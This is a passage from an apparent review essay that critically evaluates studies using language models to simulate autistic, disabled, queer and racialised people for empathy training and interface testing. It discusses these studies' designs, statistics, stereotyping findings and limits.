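*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach to the student simulation. Its developers never mentioned autism to the model because they worried that the word might trigger biases. Instead, they gave GPT-4o worked examples of literal readings, blunt replies and suitable feedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled some messages with emojis. The NeuroDivSim design tool goes further and has no neurodivergent character.

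The user gives NeuroBridge a name and a topic, and it creates a character who shares the user's interest. In one example, Mark wants to discuss machine learning with Julia. He types, "How can I speed up a vision model running on an embedded device?" NeuroBridge rewrites this in three ways and has him choose the best one for an autistic communication style. The three versions are questions about what methods he could use, whether there is a way to do it, and whether Julia knows how.

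If Mark picks "Is there a way", Julia asks whether he wants to know if it is technically possible or wants specific methods. A panel then explains both readings, recommends the version that asks for methods, and provides a follow-up message that starts by apologising for being unclear. If he asks for methods straight away, Julia suggests some and the panel explains why his choice worked.

Julia's question is reasonable, but the exercise is slightly unfair to Mark. His own sentence was already clear. The tool made it ambiguous and then corrected him for choosing an ambiguous version.

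The four kinds of scenario involve indirect questions, figures of speech, emojis with several possible meanings, and blunt remarks that the user might take as rude. An early version had ordinary turns between the scenarios, but the developers removed them because they nearly doubled the length of the session. In the final version, every message after two practice ones tests the user on a possible misunderstanding. This teaches efficiently but probably makes talking to an autistic person seem riskier than it is.

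### What twelve participants learned

Haroon and colleagues developed NeuroBridge at Tufts University and tested it there with twelve non-autistic people. Three of the participants had in-depth knowledge or experience of autistic communication, and three had no prior knowledge. Each participant went through every kind of scenario twice while thinking aloud, then answered interview questions and rated eleven statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

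Many participants said the literal readings were plausible, even obvious in hindsight, but had never occurred to them. One had grown up with an autistic father and still hadn't considered how a chicken emoji might come across. Participants agreed that the simulation had helped them recognise differences in communication (average rating 5.8) and would influence how they talked to autistic people (5.6). When a scenario recurred, most chose the best message and used the earlier feedback to explain their choice.

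Only this last result doesn't depend on participants' opinions of their own learning. It shows only that they had learned the tool's rules, as nobody observed them with an autistic person.

The researchers also report that after the simulation, all twelve agreed that autism can be viewed "as a social difference that needs understanding by others". This is hard to interpret, because nobody asked them beforehand, and few people who volunteer for such a study would disagree. They also tended to agree (5.3) that social skills training can benefit autistic people. The two views are compatible, but NeuroBridge's developers were trying to move away from social skills training.

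In *NeuroWise*, Tang, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested a newer tool by randomly assigning 30 non-autistic adults to talk to Alex, an autistic character played by GPT-4o-mini, either with coaching or, in the control group, without it. In the scenario, Alex expects pizza every Friday, but the user has come home with strong-smelling Thai food. The coached users saw a bar showing Alex's stress level, explanations of what Alex might be feeling, and advice on what to say.

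Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with two statements, one of which was that most communication problems would disappear if autistic people followed typical social rules. On a seven-point scale, agreement fell by 0.63 among the coached users and rose by 0.30 among the others. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, which suggests that the explanations around a simulation affect users' views. But Tang and colleagues report no separate test of the rise, so it is weak evidence that talking to a simulated autistic person makes people more inclined to blame autism for communication problems, in the way that some blindfold exercises increase doubts about blind people.

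The explanations might still be wrong. Two human raters largely agreed with the stress bar, but this shows only that the bar matched their expectations, because a character has no stress to measure. Tang and colleagues say that autistic collaborators need to help design and evaluate the tool.

### Taking the character's word for it

Most of the participants in the NeuroBridge study thought its portrayal of autism was accurate. One called the character "almost creepily realistic", and another, who has an autistic sister, said it was probably as close as a simulation could get. Several were sceptical of AI at first but changed their minds because the feedback was logical and well explained. Another said they trusted it because they knew little about autism. Haroon and colleagues warn that users "may readily accept AI-generated (mis)representations of disabilities".

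Their study doesn't test this directly. The character came from careful work with autistic people, so believing in it was not necessarily a mistake. A direct test would give half the users a deliberately inaccurate character and see whether they noticed.

But some incidents support the warning. The model sometimes added emojis unrelated to the message, including a crystal ball and an alien, which one participant said would confuse non-autistic people just as much. Yet the researchers noticed that users were often willing to accept even the model's misreadings as possibly valid. Conversely, a few users thought the software had malfunctioned when the character misunderstood something they considered simple. They couldn't tell an autistic trait from a software fault, and someone whose only experience of autism is this character has no way to learn the difference.

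One participant was pleased that the character occasionally used metaphors, because this challenged the idea that autistic people can't use them. That is a good point, but the developers had set the character up to be literal, so the metaphors were an error.

One participant, however, came away thinking that the character's reading comprehension was "a bit below average". Another worried that people would take literal readings as a sign of lower intelligence, and wanted the feedback to present them more firmly as just a difference. Logical, friendly feedback may therefore lead users to trust a portrayal without respecting the people it portrays.

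### What the advisory board could and could not correct

The three advisers, all autistic students at Tufts, met the researchers for an hour at three stages of development and tried every scenario at least twice. In an early version, the character picked one meaning when a message was unclear. The advisers said they would ask which meaning the other person intended, so the developers made the character do the same. This change mattered because the character now notices an ambiguity and helps to resolve it instead of getting things wrong. The advisers also asked for fuller explanations of the literal readings, confirmed that the misleading messages could mislead, and recognised the blunt replies from their own experience.

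A non-autistic team might have got some of this wrong without realising. For example, participants found certain emojis too simple to misunderstand, but the advisory board had said that apparently simple things can be confusing in context. Without that advice, the developers might have removed those examples as unrealistic.

NeuroBridge writes new messages for every user, so the advisers could not check them in advance, and some failed in ways the review hadn't prevented. Several participants didn't find the supposedly blunt messages blunt, so they were baffled when the tool offered them replies such as "What's with the attitude?" One character offered to share its interesting experiences and then said they weren't interesting. A user could easily mistake that contradiction for autistic behaviour.

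Three students at one university also can't represent all autistic people, some of whom have an intellectual disability or don't speak. Even people who could use such a tool may disagree about what is respectful. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) audited how six models' advice changes if the user, not the model's character, is autistic. The models more often advised autistic users to avoid parties, dates and confrontations. Some of the study's 11 autistic interviewees found this supportive, and others found it infantilising.

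A board of autistic advisers could have helped Park and colleagues by reading the explanations and judging which offers of help they would welcome and which they would find patronising. The researchers' conclusion depends on that distinction, which can't be drawn from the percentages. The board would have had to leave the characters uncorrected, because the study was meant to expose the model's assumptions.

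NeuroBridge's participants suggested adding several characters with different communication styles, and putting links to autistic people's own accounts beside each scenario. The links would be especially useful for someone who has never knowingly met an autistic person, because they would give that user real accounts to compare the character with.

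## Simulated low-vision and neurodivergent users in interface design

Testing software with disabled people is slow and fairly expensive. For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) paid eight blind and low-vision people $30 an hour to do 60 everyday computer tasks, and the tasks alone took each person about three and a half hours. A simulated shopper in UXAgent, a system for testing websites, finishes a visit in a little over a minute and does not need to be recruited.

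Teams that cannot recruit disabled people often test on other people instead. *Insight* (2026) describes a test of a phone tool for blind people in which 11 sighted students looked away from the screen. According to the review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), many studies in the field rely on their own authors, students or developers. A simulated blind user may therefore be replacing a sighted student, and it could be better than the student while still being inaccurate.

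### How an agent tests a website

*UXAGENT* (2025) describes how such a test runs. A researcher supplies one example persona and the mix of ages, incomes or genders they want, and a language model writes as many personas as they need. Each persona gets a goal and a web browser. Software reduces the page to its text and controls, and the model describes the page, makes a plan and chooses an action, such as clicking, typing, going back or leaving. A slower parallel process generates reflections on the visit so far and adds stray thoughts to make the shopper more lifelike. Afterwards, the researcher can replay the visit and question the persona in a chat.

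In the trial, 60 personas tried to buy a jacket and 45 succeeded. Five user experience researchers studied the results as if they were running the test. They rated the simulated data 3 out of 5 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness. Nobody compared the personas with real shoppers.

UXAgent's developers say that it should not replace human participants. They see it as a way to rehearse a study and find mistakes before the team runs it with people who are hard to recruit. This use is sensible because finding such mistakes doesn't require realistic shoppers. For example, one of the five researchers noticed that the test counted actions without recording their type, which she could have learned from almost any data.

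However, the researchers also drew conclusions about people. Most of them noticed that non-binary personas bought less often, and one suspected that the shop had too few unisex jackets. She found a non-binary persona that had searched for "unisex jacket", opened a women's jacket and bought nothing. *UXAGENT* treats this as proof of her hypothesis. But the model may have searched for "unisex" only because its prompt said "non-binary", and checking the shop's stock would have been a better test.

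The trial included no disabled personas, and UXAgent would hide many of the barriers they should meet. It discards images, styling and layout, so a persona with low vision would never encounter pale grey text or a tiny button. It also gives every control a name and can relabel a generic page element as a button. A "blind" persona would therefore visit a partly repaired copy of the site, without the unnamed buttons that can make a form unusable for a blind person.

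### Predicting what someone can see

A model that receives the image itself could in principle do better. In *Not There Yet*, Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 40 people with low vision, who looked at 10 to 25 photos of scenes such as markets, living rooms and meals. For each photo, they described what they could see and answered six multiple-choice questions, for instance about the colour of a sofa. They could enlarge the photos and could always answer "I can't tell".

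GPT-4o then answered the same questions as each participant. Natalie and colleagues varied the information in the prompt about the person's sight and whether the prompt included the person's answers about other photos. They measured agreement, the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model and the person chose the same answer.

| What GPT-4o was told | Agreement |
|---|---|
| It is a sighted assistant | 0.59 |
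| It has an unspecified visual impairment | 0.59 |
| The person's diagnosis | 0.59 |
| A detailed description of the person's sight | 0.59 |
| Example answers only | 0.59 |
| Detailed description and one example, unrelated photo | 0.67 |
| Detailed description and one example, similar photo | 0.70 |
| Detailed description and nine examples | 0.70 |

The 0.59 figure recurs because participants answered about 60 per cent of the questions correctly. A model that ignores their eyesight and always answers correctly will therefore agree with them about 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o came close to this, answering 92 per cent of the questions correctly even when its prompt mentioned an unspecified visual impairment.

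One example raised agreement by up to 11 percentage points, and eight more added almost nothing. The best examples contained both the person's description of a photo and their multiple-choice answers. They made GPT-4o's answers more cautious, with words like "possibly" and sometimes a statement that it couldn't tell.

This improvement is real but may not amount to much of a simulation. A "blind" version of GPT-4o, which received no photos and always answered "I can't tell", agreed with participants 35 per cent of the time. Participants must therefore have said they couldn't tell about 35 per cent of the time and given a wrong answer only about 5 per cent of the time. A simple rule could divide participants into two groups and predict that one group always answers correctly and the other can never tell. If everyone were put in the better-fitting group, the reported averages and spreads imply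 that the rule would agree with participants at least about 74 per cent of the time. The six answers in one example would often be enough to choose the group. This crude rule might do as well as GPT-4o's best prompt without simulating low vision.

Natalie and colleagues also read the model's descriptions of the photos and found some implausible. In one, GPT-4o said it couldn't identify details, then mentioned round shapes that might be plates, contrasting colours that could be food and a background that might be tiles. This isn't obviously wrong. "I can see shapes but not details" was an option in the study's own questionnaire, and only the person whose sight GPT-4o was imitating could say whether the description fits.

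The example also has to come from a real person, so the method could at most extend what a participant has already contributed. Collecting the example and a description of the person's sight takes about 15 minutes. Natalie and colleagues do not consider the method ready to inform decisions by itself. They want blind and low-vision people to help decide how much agreement is enough, and to know how people feel about having their experience simulated.

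Newer models also benefit from examples. Chen gave three commercial models from 2026 ten examples of a viewer's choices between ways to split subtitles into lines. The models predicted the viewer's other 20 choices with agreement of 0.72 to 0.76, compared with 0.74 for a simple statistical predictor. Removing the persona made no difference, whereas GPT-4o had needed both the examples and the description. The difference between the tasks may explain these results, because a description of someone's sight is more useful for predicting which photos they can make out than where they like a line to break.

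### Changing the picture instead of the prompt

To check whether colour-blind people can read a chart, a designer can describe colour blindness to a model or alter the chart's colours. The first method has worked poorly. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) found that models could explain colour blindness but still answered as if they had normal colour vision.

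The newer models Chen tested did change their answers when playing colour-blind people, but unreliably. They sorted coloured caps by hue, a standard test in which each type of colour blindness produces a characteristic order. Claude Opus 5.5 produced the right kind of order in 44 of 60 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 37 and GPT-6 Sol in 13. When playing red-blind people, Opus and Gemini usually gave the order typical of green-blind people. When Chen removed the persona and recoloured the caps to imitate each type of colour blindness, the three models got 54 to 59 right. Blurring photos also worked, reducing accuracy in all 14 models tested, and in seven of them by about as much as in people.

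Altering the image has limits, however. Chen used eye-chart scores and contrast sensitivity to build a filter for each of 56 readers with low vision. With five of seven models, the filters gave roughly the right average reading limit for the group. But they were less accurate for individuals than assuming that the smallest print a person can read matches their eye-chart score. The filters could not, for example, represent damage to the centre of the retina, which makes sentences harder to read than single letters.

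A filter also doesn't help with preferences. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers in Chen's data preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English speakers. Every persona, deaf or hearing, preferred two lines. A company that tested only deaf personas would have seen a perfect match and could have concluded that the simulation worked.

### Keyboards, magnifiers and screen readers

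As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study comparing a model that works only from a screen reader's output with blind people doing the same tasks. The closest is by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, who gave their 60 tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that can operate a computer. They tested it under normal conditions, with only a keyboard, and with the screen magnified to 150 per cent.

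| | Tasks completed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Sighted people (average) | 59.5 |
| Blind and low-vision people (average) | 51 |
| Sonnet 4.5, normal | 47 |
| Sonnet 4.5, keyboard only | 25 |
| Sonnet 4.5, magnified screen | 17 |

The keyboard-only agent failed 35 tasks. If a team treated each failure as a sign of a barrier, at least 26 of these warnings would concern tasks that the average blind or low-vision participant could do. A newer agent would probably fail less often, but that alone wouldn't make it a better stand-in, because an agent that completed every task wouldn't flag the nine that the average participant couldn't do.

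Taking away the agent's mouse imitates only how screen-reader users enter commands. The participants waited for the speech to finish before they acted, and often repeated an action to check that it worked. They pressed about 179 keys per task, some moving through the page item by item and others jumping with shortcuts. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues conclude that the agent did not reproduce these habits.

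Agents also make many mistakes that have nothing to do with accessibility. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent for three weeks as an assistant rather than a simulated user. GPT-5 successfully carried out only 52.5 per cent of their commands. When an agent this unreliable gets stuck on a form, the design team can't tell whether the form or the agent is at fault.

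### Twelve click tests, run again with GPT

A first-click test is much simpler than operating a computer, because people only look at a screenshot and show where they would click to do something, such as activate a membership. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used GPT-4.1 to repeat twelve such tests that organisations had already run, covering 45 tasks and 3,431 participants. The model received the screenshot, a list of the places to click and a description of the whole sample, and estimated how many people would choose each place.

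GPT-4.1's most popular choice matched the participants' in 32 of the 45 tasks (71 per cent), but the overall distribution of clicks differed significantly in 53 per cent of tasks. People clicked on an average of 9 different places per task, compared with 5.4 for GPT-4.1. In most screenshots, GPT-4.1 put nearly all its clicks on a single place whose label was related to the wording of the task, whether or not people clicked there.

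Simulating participants one at a time made the match with human clicks worse. The simulated clicks differed significantly from the human ones in 96 per cent of tasks, because nearly every persona clicked in the same place. GPT-5.2, a newer model, spread its clicks more widely but did not match people significantly better.

Kuric and colleagues did not give the real and simulated results to design teams, so we have to infer which decisions would have changed. In the real tests, people confused similar labels, clicked on banners they expected to lead somewhere, and went to the contact page when they couldn't find the information. A team that saw this might rename a menu item or turn the banner into a link. These mistakes were mostly missing from the simulated clicks, so a team that saw only those would probably have kept the design. It might also have spent time on invented problems, since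 GPT complained about the loading speed of what was only a picture.

All three researchers work for UXtweak, which hosted the original tests on its platform and has a commercial interest in tests with people. The 53 per cent figure also depends partly on sample size, because a larger sample makes a small difference statistically significant. But neither point explains why the most popular choice was wrong in 13 tasks.

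The study concerns users in general and gives no separate results for disabled people, but it gives some reason to doubt that simulations would represent them well. The simulation sometimes left out even the most popular human choice, so if 5 participants in 100 overlooked a menu because of their eyesight, it would probably leave out their behaviour too. Describing the sample's age, education, personality and relevant experience did not significantly change GPT-4.1's clicks, although these descriptions did not cover disability. Some participants said that cognitive conditions had made information hard to process, while the nearest equivalent from GPT was a generic complaint about small text.

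We can't infer much more than that. A prompt that names a disability might well change the clicks, as it changed the answers of Chen's low-vision readers, but it wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to those of people with that disability. We can't learn anything from first-click tests about blind people who use screen readers, because they don't navigate by looking at a picture and clicking on it.

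### A hotel booking in NeuroDivSim

Beckefeld and Detjen show how NeuroDivSim works without speaking as a neurodivergent person. Their example is a traveller booking a hotel in Berlin on a laptop in an open-plan office, with people talking nearby, notifications appearing and a meeting coming up.

The designer describes this situation in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a list of steps, such as filling in the search form and comparing offers. The model also scores the task, the interface and the surroundings from 0 to 100 on qualities such as reading demand, clutter and noise. The designer corrects anything that looks wrong, and the language model plays no further part.

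Next, the designer chooses a set of cognitive assumptions. The "ADHD-informed" set contains values for attention, distraction, working memory, task switching and reading. Fixed formulas then update the traveller's attention, fatigue and reading speed for each second of the booking. In the example, attention drops noticeably at the search form. This triggers a rule that recommends making the next action clearer, for instance by emphasising the main button and removing competing elements.

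| Assumptions | Completion time | Error-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 373 seconds | 81.07 |
| Dyslexia-informed | 389 seconds | 86.72 |
| ADHD-informed | 399 seconds | 88.75 |

This design avoids several faults of the chatbots in earlier sections. It has no character that could be relentlessly cheerful or invent memories. The booking stays the same in all three runs, so any difference comes from assumptions that the designer can inspect and change. When Persona-L gives an odd answer about employment, the cause is much harder to find.

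The extra 26 seconds for ADHD come from assumptions that Beckefeld and Detjen made. They took the direction of each assumption from research but chose the numbers themselves, without fitting them to anyone's behaviour, and they say the figures are not predictions. The tool can calculate the effects of assuming that people with ADHD are more distractible, but it can't show that someone with ADHD puts on headphones and books the hotel without trouble. It also depends on the language model's list of steps, which may omit the step where people get stuck.

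The diagnostic labels may not add much. Even the generic traveller has an error-risk score of 81, and the tool also suggests clearly marking the required fields, which would help almost anyone. A designer could vary a simulated user's attention directly without calling the result ADHD. Beckefeld and Detjen want future versions to move in this direction, and warn that the present labels and precise-looking scores could reinforce stereotypes.

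Ten people with experience in software or design tried an earlier version of the tool. They found its purpose easy to understand but had some trouble interpreting the results. The pilot did not test whether the tool leads to better designs, or compare the tool's output with how people with ADHD book hotels.

### Rule checks, predicted barriers and reported experience

Much of the confusion about these tools comes from conflating three kinds of statement, all of which appear in the GPT-4o report about Ichiro, an invented man with cerebral palsy whose taps miss their targets.

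| Statement | Kind of task | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The "Follow" button is 43 units high and should be 48 | Checking a rule | Measuring the button |
| His taps will often miss it | Predicting a barrier | Watching people with similar movements use it |
| Missing it frustrates him | Reporting an experience | Asking someone to whom it has happened |

Ordinary software can check many accessibility rules by inspecting the code, and a persona adds nothing to these checks because the results don't depend on who uses the app. But some people may still be unable to complete a task in an interface that follows the rules. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues confirmed that all 60 of their tasks could be done with a keyboard. One task was to record part of the screen. All eight sighted participants did it by dragging the mouse, but all eight blind and low-vision participants failed because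 they didn't know the complicated keyboard shortcuts for it.

Predicting a barrier means predicting what people will do, so the evidence has to come from people with the relevant need. A good test counts false alarms as well as missed barriers, and checks whether the persona does better than a simple rule based on the same facts. Chen's reading personas did no better than such a rule.

Showing that a barrier exists is easier than showing that none does. One blind customer who can't submit a form proves that the form has a problem. If eight testers all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, because eight successes in a row would then happen about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Small human tests therefore can't certify that an interface is accessible, and tests with simulated users are even weaker evidence. A simulated complaint can still be worth checking.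 If it is wrong, a tester loses a few minutes, whereas a team that trusts a simulated success may release a form that some customers can't use.

Better models could make more accurate predictions, but a simulated complaint would still not be a report of experience, because nobody had the experience. If GPT-4o writes that missing the button is frustrating and a man with athetoid cerebral palsy agrees, the model has correctly predicted what he would say. He might just as easily say that he stopped noticing years ago, or that the button is fine and the pop-up covering it is the real nuisance.

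## Queer and racialised characters in generated dialogues and personas

A persona that tests a sign-up form should mention its disability whenever the disability affects the task. In other conversations, a persona's identity may be irrelevant. A gay man discussing his rent or a sore throat usually has no reason to mention that he is gay. Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) investigated how often models mention identity anyway in *Unequal Voices*.

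### Patients, tenants and employees

Ghosal and colleagues used 20 phrases for queer people, such as "gay man", "trans woman" and "genderqueer person", and 12 for everyone else. Nine of the 12 also named an identity, such as "straight woman" or "cis man" (cis means not transgender), and the other three were "man", "woman" and "person". Six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families played these people as patients, tenants, employees, students asking a professor for a letter of recommendation, and people chatting about work, family and holidays. The models also played the other speaker, such as a doctor whose patient is a trans man.

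The prompts deliberately included little detail. In one, the model played a trans man talking to his doctor, whose only line was "Hi." A language model then judged whether each text referred to gender or sexuality. The table shows the percentage of texts that did when the model played the patient or the student.

| | Queer patients | Other patients | Queer students | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
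| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 1.2 | 15.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.8 | 2.3 | 36.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.6 | 2.4 | 43.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 22.2 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 42.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.7 | 10.0 | 51.9 | 25.1 |

A label in the prompt can't explain the gap, because most of the other patients had one too. A model told it was a straight man rarely mentioned being straight. The larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 both referred to queer patients' identities more often than the smaller versions did.

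The judge was imperfect. When Llama 3.1 70B played the professor, the judge flagged 32 per cent of the letters about queer students and 34 per cent of those about other students, perhaps because it sometimes counted ordinary words like "she". Such miscounting is less likely to have affected the results for the patients, who speak as "I".

In Gemma's dialogues, the most common topics for both queer and other patients included medical care, gratitude and frustration. Identity, pronouns, transition and hormone replacement therapy were among the most common topics only for the queer patients, while symptoms were among them only for the others. Ghosal and colleagues compare this with "trans broken arm syndrome", in which doctors ask trans patients about their gender or transition when the patients have come about something else.

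The comparison is imperfect because the simulated patients have no broken arm or other stated reason for the visit. The model has to invent one, and the only fact it has is the patient's identity. One of the three patient prompts also specifies anger at the doctor, and being misgendered would explain that anger. A better test would say in the prompt that the patient has a broken arm and count how often the conversation still turned to gender.

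The shift is clearer in Llama 3.3 70B's answers to a question that asked only about holiday plans. As "a person", the model said it was looking forward to Christmas dinner at its parents' house and perhaps some skiing. As "a cisgender person", it said it planned to host the family on Christmas Eve and maybe take a trip to the mountains. As "a transgender person", it said it felt anxious, called the holidays "a bit of a minefield" and planned to spend them with a "chosen family" of friends. As "a queer person", it said it was excited about a vegan potluck with people who get its pronouns right and don't mind its rainbow-coloured socks.

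The other character's dialogue changes too. In a meeting about a genderqueer woman's missed deadlines, the supervisor stops to check whether she still prefers "they/them". The model invented this preference, since the prompt had used "her".

### "Straight man" as a control

A revised version of *Unequal Voices* tests four open models, including the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It separates characters with a non-queer label, such as "straight man", from those with no label. The simulated student group in the autism study lacked this kind of control.

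Ghosal and colleagues removed all identity terms from the texts and trained a simple program to predict each character's group from the remaining words. It identified queer characters more reliably than either of the other groups in 18 of 20 combinations of model and setting. The exceptions were Llama's medical conversations and Qwen's letters of recommendation.

They also measured how far the topics differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares of each topic in two sets of texts, and M is the average of P and Q, then

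JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The divergence is 0 if the two sets cover the same topics in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no topic in common. Suppose 60 per cent of queer patients talk about transition and 40 per cent about symptoms, while all other patients talk about symptoms. The divergence is then about 0.40.

The queer characters' topics differed significantly from those of both other groups in every model and setting. But with 18,600 texts for each model and setting, even a small difference could be statistically significant, and the letters of recommendation for the three groups shared many topics.

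Human readers also found queer characters easier to identify, but the instructions helped them. These included solved examples in which a speaker who expects to be misgendered at a family dinner is very likely queer, and one who mentions only general family tension should count as non-queer. The readers' success therefore partly reflects these hints.

### Named identities and defaults

Linguists call a form "marked" when it adds something to the ordinary form, as the English plural "cats" adds an -s to "cat". The same idea applies to people. American writers often mention that a person is Black but not that a person is white, so readers tend to assume that someone whose race isn't mentioned is white.

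One of the simulated men in *Unequal Voices* talks about his "wonderful wife" and two children. This reveals his sexuality as plainly as mentioning a boyfriend would, but most readers wouldn't say he was talking about his identity, because they treat being straight as the default.

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) used this idea to find stereotypes without listing them in advance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 2,700 descriptions of people from five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. The researchers treated "white" and "man" as the defaults and looked for words that were unusually common in descriptions of everyone else. For Black women, a word had to distinguish their descriptions from those of white people and from those of men.

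The test is a z-score like the one Bombieri and colleagues later used on posts by disabled personas. Before comparing two groups, the researchers add the word's count in the other texts to both sides, so that a few chance appearances of a rare word don't produce a high score. If a and b are the adjusted counts of the word, and A and B the adjusted totals of all words,

z = [log(a ÷ (A − a)) − log(b ÷ (B − b))] ÷ √(1/a + 1/b).

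In an invented example, each group's descriptions contain 10,000 words, the other texts contain 50,000, and each of the two words below appears 20 times in those other texts.

| | Black women | White people | Men | z against white people | z against men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "resilience" | 40 | 5 | 10 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| "soft" | 40 | 30 | 5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

The adjusted counts for "resilience" are 60 for Black women and 25 for white people, out of 60,000 words each, which gives a z-score of 3.7. The word passes the threshold of 1.96 in both comparisons, so it is included in the list for Black women. "Soft" is excluded because it distinguishes women from men but doesn't distinguish Black women from white people.

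In one persona GPT-4 wrote, a Black woman looks in a mirror and sees "an unspoken strength and resilience" and hair passed down from "generations of strong Black women". In another, a white man looking in a mirror notices that he burns without sunscreen. Cheng and colleagues argue that such flattering words can still reduce a person to a story about her group.

They also compared the descriptions with ones that Black and white Americans had written for an earlier study. Using lists of stereotypical words, they found more stereotypes in the models' descriptions. The lists were unreliable, though. GPT-3.5's descriptions of white characters contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its descriptions of Black characters did. The models also used only the favourable words on that list, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "violent" or "lazy", so a check for insults alone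 would have found nothing wrong.

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 people and three models how society views seven groups, including bisexual, nonbinary and heterosexual people. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 ranked the groups much as people did, but gave them more favourable scores overall. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed a different pattern.

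The models wrote more negatively about bisexual and nonbinary people both when asked for society's views and in creative texts, where they focused on hardship. The creative texts matter more, because repeating society's views when asked for them is not a fault. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but Ostrow and Lopez expect newer ones to behave similarly.

### What 126 people wrote about themselves

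*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with newly collected human ones. The participants were 28 Black, 22 American Indian or Alaska Native, 26 Asian, 21 Hispanic or Latino, 23 white and 6 multiracial or other Americans. Each answered six questions about topics such as their average day, values and skills. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered as a persona matching each participant, at four levels of detail ranging from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

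The table gives some of the words that set each group apart from white personas or white participants.

| | Models | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, justice, uplift, jazz | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, land, wisdom | learn, business, festival, native |
| Asian | immigrant, parents, heritage, kimchi | math, anime, games, patient |
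| Hispanic or Latino | abuela, salsa, roots, arroz | technical, science, god, design |

Most of the participants' words concern work, interests and beliefs, while the models' words mainly concern ancestry, culture and struggle. Still, critics might also have called it a stereotype if a model had written "math" and "anime" for the Asian personas.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues define several harms:

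- **Stereotyping** reduces a person to racial symbols such as "heritage" or "salsa", even when the prompt supplies plenty of other facts.
- **Exoticism** uses cultural details such as "aloha", "abuela" and "jazz" as decoration, so that the person seems colourful but never ordinary.
- **Erasure** makes the members of a minority group so alike that they become interchangeable. It is closer to flattening than to leaving the group out.
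- **Benevolent bias** hides a stereotype behind praise, for instance for strength through struggle. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Hispanic personas' answers had an average sentiment of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for the Hispanic participants.

The evidence for erasure is fairly good. When the models knew only a persona's race, their diversity score was 1.68 for white personas and between 1.10 and 1.39 for the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native ones. Human scores were between 1.86 and 1.97 for all five groups. The formula printed in the paper averages 1 − cosine similarity over all pairs of texts, which cannot exceed 1.05 for 21 or more texts. The researchers probably doubled it, as they did with two of their other measures, which wouldn't change the order of the groups.

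They also cite a "novelty" score as evidence of exoticism, but this adds little to the evidence from the words themselves. The score measures how far a group's diversity is from that of the whole collection, so a group of very similar personas automatically scores as novel.

The comparison with people also favours the participants somewhat. They were describing themselves and had no reason to mention race, whereas the models' prompts began with something like "You are a 32-year-old Black woman". That wording could reasonably lead a model to emphasise race. It can't explain the whole difference, because race stayed prominent even when it was one of six facts in the prompt.

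### Characters without a label

*The Personality Trap* describes an experiment in which five models invented characters without being told their race. Each model received answers to a 24-question personality test, which GPT-4o had generated in an earlier study, and made up a person to fit them. The models placed most of their characters in big American cities, but no model made more than about 1 per cent of them Black. GPT-4o's characters were 99 per cent white. Together with the audit, this suggests that models seldom create a Black character unless the user asks for one, and that they then have the character talk a great deal about being Black.

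The researchers then changed the answers to give every character the maximum score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of LGBTQ+ characters rose from 30 to 94 per cent in GPT-4o and from 3 to 99 per cent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the other three models, it stayed at 3 per cent or less. The researchers know of no evidence linking high psychoticism to being LGBTQ+ and worry that the models treat these identities as pathological.

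A milder explanation is possible, because none of the six questions that measure psychoticism is about aggression. They ask, for example, whether marriage is old-fashioned, whether it is better to follow society's rules and whether debt would worry the person. GPT-4o and Claude may have made personas who reject marriage and rules queer because the models associate being queer with rebellion. That is still a stereotype, and a company that built its test users from personality scores could end up with hardly any conventional queer people among them.

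Over-representation also occurs without extreme personality scores. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explicit prompts produced more characters with minority sexual orientations than real statistics suggest. GPT-4o-mini made all 50 of the women it generated bisexual.

### How often should identity come up?

A character whose identity never matters would be unrealistic too. A trans man may avoid doctors because of how one treated him, and a gay man may dread Christmas with his family. Ghosal and colleagues accept that some groups have certain experiences more often, for example that queer people in India face more discrimination at work. But they point out that queer people also have routine conversations, and that neither of two contrasting answers about the holidays is a problem by itself. It becomes a problem when nearly every queer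 character gives the same kind of answer.

That is a good reply, but their test is stricter than the reply implies. They argue that all groups should discuss similar topics in neutral settings, and they treat any significant divergence as a finding. If queer people have more conflict with their families, even perfectly realistic conversations would show some divergence. The generated divergence should match the divergence between real queer and non-queer people, which is probably above zero.

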